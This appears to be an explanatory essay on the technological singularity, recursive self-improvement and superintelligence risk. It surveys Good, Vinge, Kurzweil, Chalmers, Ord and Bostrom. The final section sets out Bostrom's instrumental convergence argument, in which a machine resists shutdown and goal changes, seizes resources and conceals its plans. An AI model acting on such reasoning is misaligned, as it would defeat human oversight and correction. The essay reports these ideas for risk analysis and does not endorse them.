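# Why the Singularity Is Taken Seriously: Superintelligence and the Risk of Human Obsolescence or Extinction

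## What superintelligence and the singularity mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too alien for people to predict or control. Most accounts start from superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the prospect since the 1950s, but for most of that time it stayed close to science fiction. Policymakers now routinely discuss it, partly because many of the people who build AI, including signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction, say the technology might make humans obsolete or extinct.

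### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Most computer programs do one kind of thing. A chess engine can beat every living grandmaster but cannot book a train ticket, whereas a single AGI system could do both and also draft a contract.

The term "capable humans" makes this definition ambiguous. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has forecast the arrival of AGI since the 1990s, described it on the radio programme Science Friday as the stage where "basically a computer can do anything a human can do", without specifying which human. According to a book review on the legal website JD Supra, Kurzweil's standard is matching the top experts in every field at once, which no single person has ever done. The reviewer suspects that Elon Musk and others who predicted AGI in 2025 or 2026 could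 be right only if they meant the average person. Two forecasters can therefore give dates years apart mainly because they define AGI differently.

Superintelligence lies well beyond either bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word in a 2014 book of that name. Miles Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), repeats an illustration Bostrom took from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom's reasons have to do with hardware and software. Unlike a brain, a digital mind can copy itself, and its makers can edit it and add memory and processing power.

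In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" means a mind of human quality that runs much faster than ours. At a million times our speed, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. "Strong superhumanity" means a better kind of mind. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which would probably not arrive at a single human insight even if it ran at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time.

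All these definitions describe intelligence as what a system can do, separately from the goals it pursues. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. Brundage quotes an example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, in which an AI instructed to keep humans safe and happy might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The AI would have followed its instructions literally and very competently. Alignment also depends on whose intentions count, since an AI system could match its owner's intentions perfectly and still be a menace to everybody else.

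### Three meanings of "singularity"

The oldest of the three ideas is the intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. Alan Turing came close to the idea in a 1951 passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). He thought that machines, once they could think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war, described how such an explosion could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine should be able to improve on its human designers' work by improving itself. The improved machine could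 then do the same again. Predictions of how far and how fast this would go depend on the growth model one assumes.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to a Gizmodo article, writers who quote the passage often omit this condition and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Together, the two suggest that Good thought humanity needed the machine and saw that the outcome would then depend on its obedience. He seems to have grown more pessimistic. According to his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, he wrote in an unpublished 1998 statement that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction. He had also thought it more likely than not that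 someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Vinge, unlike Good, called this a "singularity", meaning a point beyond which the future cannot be predicted. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry traces this use to a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In it he compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and said the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". Vinge, a novelist, wrote that authors who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the cause was the arrival of something smarter than people, which need not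 be a computer program. His 1993 essay also allowed for computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain.

In the abstract of the 1993 essay, Vinge also predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 without anyone having created it. He was more careful in the body of the essay, where he said he would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030". It did not come before 2005, and as of December 2026 the window has four years left.

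Kurzweil uses the word for steady acceleration. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so that progress compounds, and he reckons that its pace doubles about every ten years. Count each decade at the pace it reaches by its end. The first decade of this century then holds 20 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000, the next holds 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the last. The total is 20,460 years, which matches Kurzweil's claim that the century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress. (Smooth compounding gives nearer 15,000, which hardly changes the point.)

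An exponential curve like this has no singularity in the mathematical sense, which is a point where a quantity goes to infinity, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks to zero. Kurzweil accepts that a quantity that doubles every ten years is finite at every date. He says the steep part of the curve looks like a rupture to people with unaided brains, and he expects people to keep up by merging with their machines. He also thinks we can say meaningful things about life after the singularity, which Vinge doubted.

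Yudkowsky compared the three meanings in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI. He argued that the modest versions of the claims support one another but the bold versions conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099. But if superhuman minds are unpredictable, the forecaster has no basis for predicting what they will build. And if those minds design their own successors, they will not keep to a timetable set by human engineers.

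The bold form of Vinge's thesis, that nobody can foresee anything about a world with superintelligence, would also undermine warnings about AI, because nobody could then foresee danger either. Yudkowsky illustrates the thesis with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, noting that one would have to play as well as it does to know its next move. But a spectator who could not guess a single move could still have said who was likely to win. Warnings about superintelligence rest on predictions of this coarser kind.

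Some of the vocabulary has since settled. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats the singularity as the hypothesised end state and the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it. It calls the mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design better AI, which then contributes more. Public usage is looser. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", and described it as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. This is the singularity in Kurzweil's sense rather than Vinge's, in which Altman's statement would mean that the human era was over.

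### How the idea became a warning

The best-known early alarm came from Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker. In 1998 he ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar and listened to him argue with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Searle may be right, but his reply did not address what robots could do, and Joy left troubled.

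The result was an essay in *Wired* magazine, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy calculated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to make intelligent robots possible. He had never felt that he was designing a thinking machine, but now he wondered whether he was making tools for "the technology that may replace our species". He had the same fear about genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms), because their products, like robots, might copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research altogether, and cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

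The most quoted passage in Joy's essay comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called his acts criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning here. Kaczynski supposed that machines can do everything better than people can. Either people let the machines make the decisions, one convenient step at a time, until they are too dependent to stop, or a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. The machines do not rebel in either case. Joy asked his friend Danny Hillis, who had built supercomputers, about the passage and similar material from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

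Joy wrote as a worried engineer, and his essay covers three technologies and includes a good deal of autobiography. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) systematically examines just one danger, including how people might build a superintelligence, why the default result might be catastrophic, and what they could do beforehand. Bill Gates and Musk recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety. Brundage's review credits Bostrom with refuting the assumption that the future risks of AI need no serious thought today. Brundage also complained that newspaper rebuttals kept citing the limitations of AI in 2014 and 2015, although Bostrom was arguing for preparing for systems that might be decades away.

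### What AI can do in December 2026

The limitations of AI are harder to point to than they used to be. The leading public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents, pursuing a task through many steps and using other software along the way. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics. However, Zhang and colleagues found no deployed system that had convincingly achieved the kind of self-improvement Good imagined, in which a system raises its own capacity to improve and not just its performance on a task. Today's models surpass the best humans at some tasks but not at practically all of them, so they fall short of superintelligence. Whether they count as AGI depends on which humans they are compared with.

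### Existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of every human being, leaving no descendants. Kurzweil and Joy disagree about what would count as a descendant. Kurzweil hopes people will gradually replace their brains with machinery, and he would say that human civilisation had continued if they did. Joy thought the resulting robots would not be our children in any sense.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population but was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered. Such a catastrophe could also happen without anyone dying. A small group could use obedient AI to watch and police everybody else so thoroughly that no revolt could ever succeed, and its tyranny would last as long as there are people. Or machines could run the world and look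 after a contented human population that never again decides anything important. Kaczynski described something close to this, with humanity reduced "to the status of domestic animals". Vinge thought that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility.

### The case in five premises

The argument that superintelligence deserves to be taken seriously comes down to five claims.

1. Superintelligence may come, perhaps fast. People may succeed in building it, and recursive self-improvement may make the passage from AGI to superintelligence a short one.
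2. Its goals may not be ours. Its developers may fail to align it, and it may pursue ends that they never intended.
3. It could then kill or subjugate us. A superintelligence at odds with humanity could bring about an AI takeover, which means that AI systems gain decisive control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive.
4. Even obedient AI could make us superfluous. Human obsolescence is the condition in which nobody needs people any longer for work, defence, discovery or government. It might end in disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of the ability to shape its own future.
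5. A credible risk of this size deserves attention now, before anyone can prove that the harm will come.

These claims can be judged separately. A takeover requires that the machine exist, that it have goals people do not share, and that it be able to achieve them, so a good argument against any one of these conditions is also a good argument against the danger of takeover. The danger of obsolescence would remain, because it does not require hostile goals and may not require superintelligence; AGI that is cheap enough might be sufficient. "Credible" is also a weaker word than "likely", so someone who thinks that all will probably go well can still accept the last claim. Accepting it does not commit anyone to Joy's relinquishment or to any other particular remedy.

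## Can AI progress feed on itself without limit?

The first of the five claims is that superintelligence may arrive, possibly soon after AGI. How soon depends on recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI helps make better AI. Some feedback of this kind has existed since engineers began using computers to design computers. The dispute is about how strong it can become and how long it can last.

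### Chalmers's argument

Good described the intelligence explosion in a few sentences. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned it into an argument with separate premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument fails. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument runs as follows.

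1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Every step in Chalmers's argument is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040.

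He gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a biological machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Also, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to produce it faster.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the method used to create human-level AI. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain more and more exactly would also produce only human-level intelligence. But the makers of a machine that learns can improve its learning algorithm or train it for longer. Today's leading AI systems are machines that learn, so the premise looks more plausible now than in 2010.

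The third premise contains the explosion itself. It rests on Good's reasoning that a machine better than people at designing machines could build a better one still. Chalmers saw that this works only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption he named the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence eventually passes any given level. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence keeps rising without ever getting more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

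His evidence for the thesis was Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Thorstad adds that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers. Both objections seem right. The Turing example cannot support a claim about every later generation of machines, and whether returns grow or shrink has to be measured.

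### The growth equation

Economists and forecasters usually model the feedback with one equation. Let A stand for the capability of AI. Then

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the absolute increase in capability per unit of time, not the percentage increase. The constant k sets the pace, and r sets the strength of the feedback. The easiest way to see what r does is to compare how long each doubling of capability takes with how long the previous one took.

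| r | Length of each doubling | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice the one before | a straight line |
| 1/2 | 1.4 times the one before | faster than a line, slower than an exponential |
| 1 | the same as the one before | exponential |
| 2 | half the one before | infinite at a finite date |

Any value of r above 1 gives the last result. With r at 1.1, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings fit into about fifteen times the length of the first, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Forecasters who use the equation think it may fit for a while, as an exponential curve fits the early growth of a bacterial colony, but that something else will take over before the date when the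 equation gives infinite capability.

The value of r comes from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In his equation, the rate at which new technology appears depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the technology they already have, A:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of one researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers often duplicate work or get in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β is greater than 0 because researchers find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, the power of A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth slows. According to Jones, technology has kept growing exponentially because the population has grown too.

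AI could change the supply of researchers. If AI systems do the research, the amount of research labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. Let A now stand for that efficiency. Then L = C × A, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β. Even with no new chips, r is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means that the extra labour from each improvement helps more than the loss of easy ideas hurts. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.3, r would be 1.2 and the process would run away. If β were 0.8, r would be 0.7 and it would slow down. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

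Strictly, this model covers only cheaper AI labour. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Why the length of each cycle matters

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple example of runaway growth in 1985. Suppose engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and AI programs running on those computers then replace the engineers. After the first doubling, the programs think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or four years in total, at which point the speed is infinite. In the equation above, this is the case where r is 2.

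The result changes if no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so after 46.5 months the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth doubling would have taken about three weeks, but now it takes a month, as does every later one. At the four-year mark, when the speed in the original example becomes infinite, the computers are between 64 and 128 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed grows 4,096-fold every year, and by the end of the fifth year it is more than 260,000 times its starting value. This growth is extremely fast, but the speed is finite on every date.

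Ord proved a general version of this in August 2026. Real improvements come in steps, because somebody or something has to design, build and train the next system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time needed to go once round this feedback loop the generation time, a term also used for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains add up to more than any limit.

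Whether a singularity occurs depends almost entirely on the first condition. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years (1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on), the total time grows without limit. Only finitely many cycles then fit before any given date, so there is no singularity even if every cycle multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If the *n*th cycle instead takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years, the cycles shrink slightly faster and the total time is finite. A singularity then follows even if the gain in each cycle is tiny and getting smaller.

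Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. They are equal in Solomonoff's example because each cycle produces exactly one doubling. But suppose every cycle takes a month, and capability doubles in the first month, quadruples in the second and rises sixteenfold in the third. If this pattern continues, the time per doubling falls towards zero even though the cycles never get shorter, and capability is still finite at any given time.

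Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations of AI can approach zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and developing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out soon if nothing else changes. His best guess is an explosion in phases. Growth first speeds up as machines take over the work, then settles at a fast but steady exponential rate once the time between generations can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

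A growth rate of 4,096-fold a year would still be worrying, so the theorem is useful mainly for what it implies about measurement. If a laboratory's capability index grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the third, many people would announce a singularity. Ord shows that this pattern, continued for ever, never produces one. Even a long run of rising growth rates cannot show whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on how the process behaves at levels nobody has reached yet. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

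### How strong the feedback is

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power, and try to estimate how current progress compares with that condition. This "self-sustaining acceleration" requires r to be above 1, at least for a time, but does not require anything to reach infinity.

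Their loop has three links, and the strengths of the links multiply.

- Research effort improves algorithms. An estimate from 2024 has the efficiency of algorithms tripling every year, meaning that a given result needs a third of the computing power it needed a year before. Research effort also roughly tripled each year, so they set this link at 1.
- Better algorithms raise capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Data on past models give this link a strength of about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index.
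- Higher capability raises research effort. Nobody has a good measurement of this one.

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three links is greater than 1. The first two multiply to 6.5, so the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make research at least about 15 per cent more productive. Tripling research effort triples efficiency, which adds seven points to the index. Seven productivity gains of about 15 per cent then come close to tripling research effort again.

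To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index, and in a later survey Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. That is below 15 per cent, so by this estimate AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

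The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. People tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, and faster engineers do not speed up research in proportion if they still have to wait for experiments. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a doubling, the top of that range, would give only about 4 per cent a point over the same 16 points.

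But the 9 per cent figure is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity took the first 12 points to double and the last 4 to double again. The recent gain would then be 19 per cent a point, which is over the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite another estimate in which efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent if research effort were unchanged. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than the economists assumed, each unit of it is achieving less, and the threshold is higher. The comparison of 9 with 15 therefore suggests that the feedback is close enough to the threshold to matter, but not which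 side it is on.

### What the laboratories report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work went. Even if Claude had done its 26 per cent instantly, and the rest had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone only about 35 per cent faster.

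The quality of the work has also risen. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of AI research decisions made by its models and its human researchers. Models from 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive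 self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements may both be true, since AI can contribute a great deal to progress that would otherwise have slowed down, but Kavukcuoglu gave no figures with which to check this.

The best sign of actual acceleration comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published a record of its models' pretraining loss, the error a model makes when it predicts unfamiliar text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the computing power and data used to train it, would suggest a slowdown. The record covers only one company, and it doesn't establish how much of the change is due to AI systems doing research and how much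 to human ideas or larger computers. A faster fall in prediction error also doesn't mean that the models became useful seven times faster.

### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

Thorstad denies that such trends could last long enough to produce a singularity. He defines the hypothesis strictly, as the claim that accelerating growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim this strong needs far better evidence than anyone has offered.

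His main reason is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry compensated with enormous amounts of labour and money. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

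This is true, but Jones's equation already includes it, as β. The chip industry shows that progress can continue for decades while ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows fast enough. Human researchers take years to raise and train, but automated researchers become more numerous whenever AI becomes more efficient, so the question is still whether λ is greater than β. The historical evidence partly supports Thorstad. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, progress would have slowed without continual increases in research effort, and that studies of software and AI algorithms point the same way. But those studies cover periods when the technology was not yet doing the research.

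The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part may be experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that never went directly into a released model. A million AI researchers would achieve little without computers to test their ideas on. It is not known whether clever researchers can manage with fewer experiments, and the one attempt to measure this that the economists cite was inconclusive. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the process it is good at and the other parts then limit further progress.

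Thorstad also points to physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions. Limits like these rule out infinite growth. But Chalmers had already answered this kind of argument by saying it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest intelligence that physics allows. A process that levels off far above the human level would still produce a superintelligence.

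His weakest argument is about measurement. He says computing power has grown exponentially while performance at chess and Go has improved only linearly. But he measures performance by Elo rating, which Ord points out is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. The choice of scale can therefore make returns appear to grow or shrink. The same problem affects Chalmers, who acknowledged that his proportionality thesis can be true on one scale and false on another.

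### Has a machine sustained its own improvement?

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, objects that nobody has seen the kind of self-improvement that forecasters are extrapolating. He grants that some programs improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has found improvements to algorithms that help train the language model it runs on. But in both cases, people built the framework and decided what counted as an improvement.

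He compares this with attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another. Self-improving AI, he argues, would be even harder, because no example of it exists in nature. He also asks what objective could have led a machine to calculus or general relativity, since the great leaps in science did not come from getting better at a task somebody had already defined.

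Researchers have started to test one part of this question directly, which is whether a system that has revised its own method of improvement then improves faster than one that has not. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes two such experiments. The first used MetaRSI-v1, which can revise its model, its software and the rules by which it makes revisions. From the same starting point and with equal budgets for the later rounds, the version with revised rules gained 7.2 points in the second round, compared with 4.9 for the version with the old rules. After five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, but the gain per round shrank in both versions. In the second experiment, with a system named AIDE², the revised and original improvers finished almost level, at about 0.78 each.

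A machine has therefore become better at improving, which is more than Klainerman's examples show, but the improvement slowed down instead of accelerating. He is right that no system has sustained the process by itself. How much this matters depends on what one is worried about. The loop can include people, although the analogy with life assumes it can't. People already do AI research, and companies can hand it over to machines one task at a time while still supplying the chips, electricity and goals. Chemists trying to create a cell have no working cell to modify in this way.

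His point about new concepts is harder to dismiss. Evolution wasn't aiming at calculus and still produced people who discovered it, so an undirected process can lead to new concepts, but that took a very long time. Chalmers tried to avoid the difficulty by dropping general intelligence from the argument. He needs only one ability, such as programming, that helps whoever has it create systems with more of it, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. The link could fail. Cunningham and colleagues consider it a serious possibility that AI will improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including software and much of mathematics, and slowly at everything else.

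### Danger without a singularity

Many arguments for a sudden AI takeover have assumed an explosion within days or months, which would leave a single system more powerful than everyone else combined. Thorstad argues that anyone who gives up this assumption has more to prove. Slower progress gives rivals time to keep up and people time to react. Less powerful machines might be unable to destroy humanity even if they tried; he notes that using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. And if the threat is further away, it may be better to leave it to a richer and better-informed generation.

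The first two points are fair, and anyone who predicts a takeover has to answer them. The third assumes that without a singularity there is plenty of time, but Ord ends his paper with a case in which there is not. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else. Capability follows the same curve that human researchers would have produced, with ten years of progress in each calendar year. There is no singularity, and research need not speed up any further after the initial jump. A law that takes three years to pass would arrive after thirty years' worth of progress. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead worth five years at the old pace.

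Institutions do not automatically speed up with the technology they govern. Cunningham and colleagues list regulators, courts and democratic procedures among the things that could fall behind, and add that engineers would have less time to put safeguards in place. Acceleration limited to tasks a computer can check might make this worse, because a computer can't easily check whether a law is good or an AI system is trustworthy.

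AI progress also faces obstacles. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and businesses may adopt new systems slowly, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*. But slow adoption by businesses would not necessarily slow research in AI laboratories. If that research became ten times faster in January 2027, by the end of the year it would produce the systems otherwise expected at the end of 2036.

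## Would a superintelligence share human goals?

The second of the five claims is that the machine produced by an intelligence explosion might aim at something other than what people want. If it aimed at what people want, even a very fast intelligence explosion would be good news. In this debate, a machine's goal is the outcome its choices tend towards, as a chess program's choices tend towards checkmate. A machine can have a goal in this sense without feeling or wishing anything. A final goal is an end in itself, and an instrumental goal is a step towards a final goal.

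### Can any intelligence go with any goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and goals can be pictured as the two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, where nearly every point is a possible mind. The thesis contradicts the common assumption that a machine clever enough to outthink everybody would also work out what is right and do it. Bostrom wrote "almost" because there are exceptions. For example, a mind that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

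The thesis depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for, just as a route-finding program can direct an ambulance or a getaway car equally well. The thesis can hold even if moral truths exist and would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

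Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the case for danger is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities and more. The claim that any intelligence can go with any goal refers only to instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach goals that somebody has already set.

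The two philosophers then apply each sense of intelligence to the whole argument. If intelligence is general, orthogonality looks false to them, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, and a mind superior to ours in every respect should be able to do the same. If intelligence is only instrumental, they doubt that it would get out of control. AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human, but it has no information about anything beyond the board.

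Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal but would seldom change it. Suppose a machine that maximises the number of paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from pursuing each, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake. (One exception would be a stronger machine threatening to destroy every paperclip unless it switched.) Such a machine could understand ethics thoroughly without acting on it. AlphaZero is harmless because its skill is confined to board games, a limit that would not apply to a planner equally good at dealing with people, money and computers.

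Häggström has the stronger argument about a machine with one fixed goal. But people have many goals, often vague and conflicting, which is why reflection can change them. Nobody knows whether an advanced AI system would be more like that machine or more like a person. The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. It refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees good conduct, but leaves open what goals the systems people build will have.

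### A harmless goal, step by step

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose that a superintelligence's only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi indefinitely, which is one of Bostrom's examples.

- The digits stop if somebody switches the machine off. Staying on therefore serves the goal, even though the machine has no fear of death.
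- They also stop if somebody gives the machine a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent that.
- More processors and better programs produce more digits. Pi never ends, so there is always a use for more.
- Processors take electricity, metal and land, which people want for other things.
- People would probably try to switch off or reprogram a machine that was taking all this. It therefore has a reason to keep its plans quiet until nobody can interfere.

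The machine is never hostile to people. Most of the steps would be the same if its goal were to make paperclips or cure cancer instead of calculating pi.

The reasoning is much weaker for modest goals. An ordinary computer finds the first thousand digits of pi in well under a second, and a machine with only that goal would have no reason to acquire a power station. The danger comes from goals that are endless or very hard to reach, in a machine with few other goals to limit what it does.

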